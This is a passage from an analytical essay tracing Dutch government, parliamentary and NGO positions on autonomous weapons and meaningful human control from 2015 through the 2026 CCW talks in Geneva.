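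The house rejected the motion on 24 November. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Begroting Buitenlandse Zaken* (2015) lists only GroenLinks, the Socialist Party (SP), the Party for the Animals, 50PLUS and the Kuzu/Öztürk group in favour. Labour (PvdA), which was governing with the liberal VVD, voted against, as did the social-liberal D66.

Koenders misstated the Red Cross's position on a moratorium. The International Committee of the Red Cross had said in April 2015 that it was not calling for a ban or a moratorium "at this time", but it had not said whether a moratorium was feasible. AIV/CAVV had quoted it correctly. The ministers repeated Koenders's claim in their letter of March 2016. They corrected it in May, six months after the vote, once they had heard from the Dutch Red Cross.

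In the March letter, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert rejected in advance the development and use of fully autonomous weapons, because a state could not comply with international law when using them. They still refused to support a moratorium. In May they added that Dutch diplomacy aimed to prevent anyone from ever developing or using such weapons, but that a moratorium was technically and politically unfeasible. They also feared that talks aimed at restrictions would damage the dialogue about human control.

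A government can oppose a weapon and still think a moratorium is the wrong instrument, but some of the ministers' reasons did not fit fully autonomous weapons. They used the committee's forecast that humans would remain in control as an argument against a moratorium, yet fully autonomous weapons are by definition under no human control. If "a moratorium on what?" was a good objection, it is also unclear what they had rejected.

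The ministers also treated a moratorium as requiring an international agreement. Grashoff had asked the Dutch government to impose a moratorium, and PAX wanted a national moratorium or ban as a step towards a treaty. The Netherlands could have adopted its own moratorium without inspecting other countries or persuading the other 120 parties to the CCW. It would have given up little, since it had already ruled out the weapons. The ministers did not discuss this option in their letter or replies.

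### PAX's objections and the ministers' replies

PAX's *Killer robots*, a policy brief of April 2016, criticises the cabinet's response and repeats much of what PAX had written about the report the previous November. PAX welcomed the emphasis on meaningful human control and the plan for a formal group of experts, but found the Dutch idea of control so broad that it had lost its meaning. It urged parliament to question the cabinet about this. On 22 April the VVD, PvdA, SP, D66 and GroenLinks submitted questions, several of which closely followed PAX's objections.

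PAX mainly objected that the wider loop places human control too early. An enemy tank may be a lawful target when the weapon is launched, but then drive into a populated area. Civilians may flee towards the tank, or the enemy troops may surrender. PAX also asked who would limit the weapon's settings. It might search a single street or a whole country, for an hour or a month, and its target might be anyone in uniform or every male over 16. PAX concluded that a human had to be in control at the moment a target is selected and attacked.

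The ministers disagreed. In replies published by the Tweede Kamer, they said that weapons may in principle select and attack targets autonomously if people have enough control in the phases before and after, and if the use of the weapon is lawful. When the SP asked whether control at the moment of attack was crucial, the ministers said no, because weapons that select and attack targets themselves already existed. They also said no when D66 asked whether people must always be able to intervene.

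The ministers responded to the tank example by saying that the commander should consider beforehand whether circumstances might change in a way that affects the mission, and should not use the weapon if it is unsuitable for such a change. They thought that, with the technology of 2016, there were very few scenarios in which anyone could use such a weapon lawfully. This considerably narrows their practical disagreement with PAX, since the ministers would also not use the weapon against a tank that is likely to enter a town.

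However, this only helps with changes that a commander can foresee. The ministers did not address the part of D66's question about faulty or incomplete intelligence. They also did not explain how a commander using a weapon that nobody can stop could call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, as the rule of precaution requires. Control after the attack does not help the people near the tank, though it can establish who was responsible and improve the next decision.

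The SP asked the ministers to say where meaningful human control ends, if possible with an example. The ministers replied that they could not give an exact boundary because every situation is different, and gave no example. They set no limits on area, duration or type of target, although AIV/CAVV had warned that all of these affect control. They told GroenLinks that there must be meaningful human control over every attack, even if a single weapon carries out several. Since nobody can intervene after launch, one human decision would have to cover all of those attacks, and the ministers did not say how many it could cover.

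#### The definition

In its November paper, PAX called the wider loop a loophole. AIV/CAVV regarded existing autonomous weapons as under control and worried only about a future machine that they thought no state would want. PAX thought this defined the problem away. PvdA members had a similar worry and asked whether "autonomous" did not simply mean "without meaningful human control".

The ministers answered that this was a working definition and might still change. They had chosen one that covered existing weapons so that states could learn from how armed forces control those weapons now. They also wanted the formal group of experts to discuss the wider loop.

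The cabinet used the terms inconsistently. When the SP asked for examples of autonomous weapons under sufficient human control, the cabinet mentioned the Patriot and the Goalkeeper, which fall outside the definition because people supervise them. It said in one reply that weapons meeting the definition already existed, and in another that "lethal autonomous weapon systems" did not exist yet.

The effect of the definition is clearest in the ministers' response to an April 2015 report on accountability by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. The two organisations called a weapon "fully autonomous" if the human was out of the loop, or if supervision was so limited that the human might as well be. That would include the Harpy. The ministers, using the Dutch definitions, repeated the committee's view that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap, but still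 rejected fully autonomous weapons. Their response did not resolve the disagreement about weapons like the Harpy.

GroenLinks asked whether the Dutch definition allowed more autonomy than the Red Cross advised. PAX believed that the Red Cross wanted humans to keep control of the critical functions. The ministers pointed out that the Red Cross had not taken a position on this, and quoted its view that the matter "remains unclear". The Red Cross did not know whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks targets, whereas AIV/CAVV and the cabinet had based their policy on the view that it could. The ministers said they understood this reservation and acknowledged that using highly autonomous weapons in unpredictable or rapidly changing situations would be very risky.

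#### Weapons reviews

PAX doubted that weapons reviews would stop a dangerous weapon. Few states carried them out, fewer were open about the results, and cluster munitions had passed national reviews before states banned them.

The ministers conceded most of this. They did not know exactly which countries carried out reviews, although the First Additional Protocol obliged its 174 parties to do so. They confirmed that landmines and cluster munitions had passed review, partly because these weapons were still legal at the time. They explained that a review establishes whether a weapon can be used lawfully, so an ordinary firearm will usually pass even though its owner can commit a crime with it. The Dutch committee can attach conditions to its approval, such as specific rules for use.

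The ministers themselves said that states later banned these mines and munitions mainly because certain countries had often used them in ways that others considered unlawful. Conditions set by a Dutch committee would not have prevented that use. This supports PAX's point that reviews cannot replace international rules, especially for autonomous weapons, whose lawfulness AIV/CAVV said depends heavily on the circumstances.

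#### The five-year wait

PAX thought a review after five years would be far too late. It cited the open letter of July 2015, which said that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades. By the time PAX cited it, more than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics had signed the letter. PAX found it strange to set aside experts who were asking for limits on their own field.

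PvdA members asked what would happen if the technology developed faster than expected, and D66 asked what criteria the cabinet would use for the review and whether it could take place sooner. The ministers replied that people often overestimate or underestimate technological change. They said they would follow developments and review their position after five years, "or earlier if necessary", taking all relevant considerations into account. They did not name any criteria or say what development would prompt an earlier review. In their new advice, published in December 2021, the AIV and CAVV called for further regulation of weapons that remain under a degree of human control. They had thought such regulation unnecessary in 2015.

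#### Other countries and ethics

PAX also thought the report focused too much on how the Netherlands might use autonomous weapons. It asked what would happen if dictatorships or terrorists obtained them, or if they were used against the Dutch. It feared that governments would resort to force sooner if they did not have to risk their own troops. When the SP raised this last point, the ministers did not say whether they shared the fear, but answered that people have always developed new weapons and that the relevant question is whether international law permits them.

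PAX's main objection was ethical. It regarded handing over the decision to kill as handing over morality, and thought this harmed the dignity of the victims, the soldiers and the people the soldiers act for. It would have objected even to weapons that complied perfectly with the law. D66 asked the ministers whether it could be ethical for people to die without another human's direct involvement. The ministers repeated the committee's view that the ethical questions were "not problematic" under human control, but added that this did not mean "always good" and that armed forces should be very restrained in using highly autonomous weapons. Their answer will satisfy only someone who already accepts that a human decision in the wider loop is enough.

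### The second motion

Grashoff tried again a year later. On 24 November, in *Motie van het lid Grashoff*, Grashoff (2016) asked the government to seek a mandate at the CCW's review conference that December to negotiate restrictions on producing and using autonomous weapons. In May the ministers had said they wanted a group of experts that could discuss the subject but not negotiate. Grashoff now avoided the term "fully autonomous" and wrote that autonomous weapons "without meaningful human control" were undesirable, a view the cabinet shared.

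On 29 November, Grashoff's (2016) *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Grashoff* softened the request by replacing "restrictions" with "control". The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Begroting Buitenlandse Zaken* records that the house rejected this version the same day, though this time the PvdA and D66 voted for it. The same parties, without one independent member, lost a roll call on another motion that day by 71 votes to 76, so Grashoff's motion probably failed by only a few votes.

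## Dutch positions in the UN weapons talks and the 2021 revision, 2015 to 2026

On 12 November 2015, two weeks after Koenders had sent the AIV/CAVV report to parliament, the Netherlands asked the other CCW parties to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. They agreed only to a third informal meeting, in April 2016. The Dutch wanted a group that would discuss the subject without negotiating a treaty. The CCW's review conference created such a group in December 2016, and it first met in November 2017. The report probably had little to do with the group's creation, since other states also wanted a formal group and the Dutch made their request before the cabinet had replied to the advice.

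### The Dutch papers in Geneva

In a working paper for the 2017 meeting, the Netherlands repeated the 2015 report's definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word, including the condition that nobody can stop an attack once it has started.

A second 2017 paper, which the Netherlands wrote with Switzerland, dealt with weapons reviews. AIV/CAVV had recommended promoting these reviews, but Hennis-Plasschaert had already offered in 2013 to share the Dutch experience of such reviews, so the report may not have influenced the paper.

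The cabinet had also promised to propose, at the April 2016 meeting, a guide to how existing law applies. The CCW never adopted one. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the foreign and defence ministers of a later cabinet, wrote to parliament that the group's most tangible result had been the 11 guiding principles the CCW parties endorsed in 2019, and did not mention a guide.

Several of these principles resemble points in the 2015 report: humanitarian law applies in full, humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and people can exercise their role at various stages of a weapon's life. But the principles do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which AIV/CAVV had wanted to keep partly because states seemed to be converging on it. The resemblance does not show that the Dutch report was a source, since many states and organisations had been making the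 same points.

Hoekstra and Ollongren sorted the countries in the talks into four groups. The first thought existing law was adequate and wanted no further steps. The second wanted to clarify the law but was not yet willing to accept a ban or new obligations. The third wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and the fourth wanted to ban a large number of them. The ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to the second group, which matched its position after the 2015 advice.

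### The 2021 revision

The cabinet had promised to have the advice reviewed after five years, and on 30 June 2020 it asked the AIV and the CAVV for an update. Its questions included how much control governments still had over the technology and what the risks were if terrorist groups used such weapons. PAX had complained in 2016 that the first report paid too little attention to use by others.

A joint committee led by Jan Broeks, like Urlings a retired lieutenant general, prepared the answer. The AIV and CAVV adopted it on 3 December 2021, shortly before the CCW's next review conference. The new report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment*, recommended that the Netherlands seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for semi-autonomous ones, and also develop, buy and use semi-autonomous weapons together with its allies.

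AIV/CAVV based both parts of this advice on the same developments. The United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and South Korea were all working on autonomous weapons, and armed forces had rapidly increased their use of semi-autonomous ones since 2015. AIV/CAVV found this alarming and thought it made regulation more urgent. They also thought the Dutch armed forces could not do without such weapons, for instance because humans cannot respond fast enough to an incoming hypersonic missile. They expected worsening relations between the major powers to make international consensus less likely.

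The committee still thought existing law was sufficient in principle. It said the ban already follows from humanitarian law and that states should now write it down, preferably in a new protocol to the CCW. The rules for semi-autonomous weapons would also mainly make existing law more specific. In 2015 the two bodies had hoped to do this with a non-binding guide. In 2021 they considered the 11 guiding principles too vague and wanted the government to explore binding rules.

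The protocol would prohibit development as well as use, so it would face the dual-use and verification problems that AIV/CAVV cited against a moratorium in 2015.

#### Control from design to use

In 2015 AIV/CAVV had described meaningful human control with three general components and had said little about who should do what. They now assigned tasks to each stage:

- During design, developers should build systems whose workings people can explain, and should counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
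- During procurement, the ministry should assess how well developers have done this and put the requirements, including ethical ones, into contracts.
- Before deployment, the armed forces should train their people to work with these systems and with the artificial intelligence in them.
- When deciding to use a weapon, the people responsible need at least a basic understanding of the information it processes and of the surroundings in which it will operate.

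This is more specific than the 2015 text, and a ministry can act on it. But it keeps the main idea of the wider loop, because the control that counts is still held by the people who decide to use the weapon. PAX's objection that circumstances may change after launch also applies here, unless the weapon allows someone to intervene.

AIV/CAVV also went further than in 2015 on responsibility for malfunctions. They suggested that states consider strict responsibility, under which a state is responsible for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. This would help victims in cases where no commander was reckless, although states would first have to agree to it.

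### Whether the ban would cover the Harpy

The 2015 report used "fully autonomous weapon" for a machine, still a distant prospect, that would plan and carry out an entire attack outside human control. In 2021 the same two bodies used the term for weapons "with autonomous functions for the selection and engagement of specific targets, without human involvement". The Harpy fits this definition if "without human involvement" means that no one takes part in selecting and attacking the target. If it means that no one is involved at any stage, the Harpy falls outside the ban, because people set the limits of its search before launch.

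Elsewhere in the 2021 report, AIV/CAVV described fully autonomous weapons as ones that "self-learn rules" and select and engage targets without human involvement or without the possibility of human intervention. The Harpy does not learn rules, but nobody can intervene in its attack. Whether it counts as fully autonomous therefore depends on which of these features is decisive.

| Weapon | Status in 2015 | Banned if no human selects the specific target? | Banned if no human can intervene? | Banned only if it also learns its own rules? |
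|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Supervised, so not autonomous | Possibly, since a human supervises but does not select | No | No |
| Harpy | Autonomous, acceptable under meaningful human control | Yes | Yes | No |
| A weapon that sets its own targets and plans its own attacks | Fully autonomous, unacceptable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On its most natural reading, the first definition would ban a weapon that AIV/CAVV had used in 2015 as their main example of human control. The second passage supports this reading, because it treats a weapon as lacking meaningful human control if no one can intervene. In 2015 the two bodies had argued the opposite, that people could control a weapon they were unable to stop.

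However, they did not say they had abandoned this argument, and parts of the new report still depend on it. They again said that control is exercised throughout the whole process, starting with design. They also justified the ban by saying that fully autonomous weapons cannot apply humanitarian law independently. The Harpy could not do so either, but in 2015 they had found it lawful in suitable places because its users apply the law beforehand. The justification only works for weapons whose users do not or cannot apply the law beforehand, which would be a much smaller group.

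### The government's reply of June 2022

Hoekstra and Ollongren replied on 17 June 2022, more than six months after the two bodies had adopted the report. Their reply came too late to guide the Dutch at the December 2021 review conference, which only extended the expert group's work.

The ministers adopted the recommendation for a ban "in full" and promised to work for it internationally. The cabinet had already rejected fully autonomous weapons in 2016, but at that time it considered an international prohibition unfeasible.

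They attached several reservations. The definition should not be so broad that it covered the Goalkeeper and Patriot systems, which they considered vital to national security, or so narrow that the ban had no practical effect. All states developing autonomous weapons should join the ban. The Dutch armed forces, together with allies, had to remain free to research fully autonomous weapons that an opponent might use. AIV/CAVV had recommended banning development, so states would have to decide where permitted research ends and banned development begins.

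The ministers proposed to distinguish weapons that can be used in accordance with existing law from those that cannot. They did not mention the Harpy, but by that test it would presumably remain acceptable over open sea. A ban on the second group would forbid only what is already illegal. It could still be useful, since states disagree about what existing law forbids, but it would not require the human control over each attack that PAX had asked for.

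#### Human control and human judgment

The ministers also accepted that meaningful human control should be the starting point for regulating other autonomous weapons. They called the advisers' criteria a good basis for rules: the type of target, how long the weapon operates and over what area, the circumstances, and the interaction between human and machine. Most of these go back to the list that AIV/CAVV borrowed from Article 36 in 2015. The cabinet had set no such limits in 2016, so this is a documented case of the advice changing policy, though the ministers also cited work by the Red Cross and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

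But they declined to define meaningful human control. They wrote that a missile approaching a ship at sea calls for different restrictions from a chaotic fight in a city, and that states did not agree on the term. The SP had received much the same answer in 2016 when it asked where such control ends.

The ministers' wording had also shifted. They wrote that the main purpose of a ban was to preserve "human judgment", and that human control was needed to retain it. In 2015, AIV/CAVV had rejected judgment as a substitute for control. The new wording may make agreement easier, but a commander who carefully considers a launch has exercised judgment even if the weapon then behaves unexpectedly.

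#### What the government declined

The Netherlands would continue to encourage other states to carry out weapons reviews and share the results, but it would not support an obligation to publish them in full, citing state security and commercial confidentiality. It also thought each state should decide whether to put the duty to conduct reviews into national law. The ministers refused to let the Dutch review committee coordinate consultations with companies and researchers, since its task is legal. They promised to look into giving the committee a basis in law, and wrote that it publishes its advice online, with exceptions for confidential matters. This is considerably more open than what the cabinet promised parliament in 2016, which was only to state that a review had taken place.

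They promised only further study of strict state responsibility. For crimes by individuals, they relied on national courts, with the International Criminal Court as a backstop. This did not address the possible gap in accountability for reckless commanders that AIV/CAVV had acknowledged in 2015.

A month later the Netherlands joined Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a working paper. The seven countries proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. This put the Netherlands in the third of the four groups its ministers had described. The combination of prohibition and regulation matches the 2021 advice, but France and Germany had been promoting a similar division, so the paper cannot be attributed to AIV/CAVV alone. The weapons it would prohibit also seem closer to those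 the 2015 report considered a distant prospect than to the broader definition of 2021.

### The Dutch chair and the talks of 2024 to 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties gave the expert group a new mandate. According to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This went beyond the discussion mandate the Dutch had wanted in 2016, but it left open whether the result would be binding.

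Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 and presented a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. The May 2025 version described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The description would include the Harpy, and the phrase combines "judgement" and "control", the two words that AIV/CAVV had compared in 2015. Neither the description nor the phrase is good evidence of the report's influence, or even of Dutch policy, because a chair has to write what other states might accept.

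In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that held this view, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross also endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations. In 2015 the Red Cross was not calling for a ban or a moratorium.

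The group reached consensus in Geneva on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text defines lethal autonomous weapons. If so, states had agreed on a definition, which Timmermans wanted in 2013 before he would consider a moratorium. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, called the text an important step that the Netherlands had helped shape as chair. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) noted that the text was non-binding, though diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in over a decade. The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch was disappointed that the final report did not reflect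 all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

NPO Radio 1's *Worden de 'killer robots' van Palantir in toom gehouden* (2026) mentioned that In den Bosch attended the CCW's review conference in November, which had to decide whether to start negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. The Netherlands was not among the seven, perhaps more because it chaired the expert group than because of its opinion of the proposal.

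They did not succeed. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026). In *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Stanciuc (2026) attributed the failure to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate.

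In 2022 the Dutch government had explained that it preferred to keep working in the CCW because the major military powers take part in it, and ministers doubted that a treaty without them would be effective. Campaigners and some states wanted to move the talks elsewhere, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. The events of 2026 support both sides. The Dutch chair obtained a text that Russia and the United States accepted, but the consensus rule then allowed a small minority to prevent negotiations on it. By December 2026 the Netherlands was committed to a ban that it had little prospect of obtaining through the CCW before 2028.

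### The 2015 forecasts after ten years

The period covered by AIV/CAVV's ten-year forecasts ended in October 2025, and the forecast about swarms was broadly right. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software more than a hundred times to let small groups of drones, typically three, coordinate attacks among themselves, though soldiers still assigned the target. The groups were much smaller than the word "swarm" suggests, but they were in operational use.

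The forecasts that weapons would not by themselves weigh military advantage against civilian harm or take precautions also appear to have held. Nieuws.nl reported that autonomous weapons were in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists cited by ABC News said that drones that can strike targets independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widespread. These reports describe weapons that find and attack targets, as the Harpy already did in 2015, but not weapons that make the legal assessments required of a commander.

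It is much harder to check whether autonomous weapons remained under meaningful human control. Observers cannot tell from a drone's behaviour what its users knew about it, how thoroughly anyone had tested it, or how carefully they chose the area. The AIV/CAVV standard depends on all of these, and armies at war rarely publish such information. A human launch does not prove meaningful control either, because the two bodies had said that pressing a button is not enough.

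The forecasts did not address one development in the earlier phases of targeting. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. People decided on the attacks and carried them out with ordinary bombs, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. But if the officers' account is correct, human control weakened in the wider loop, where AIV/CAVV had expected it to be safest.
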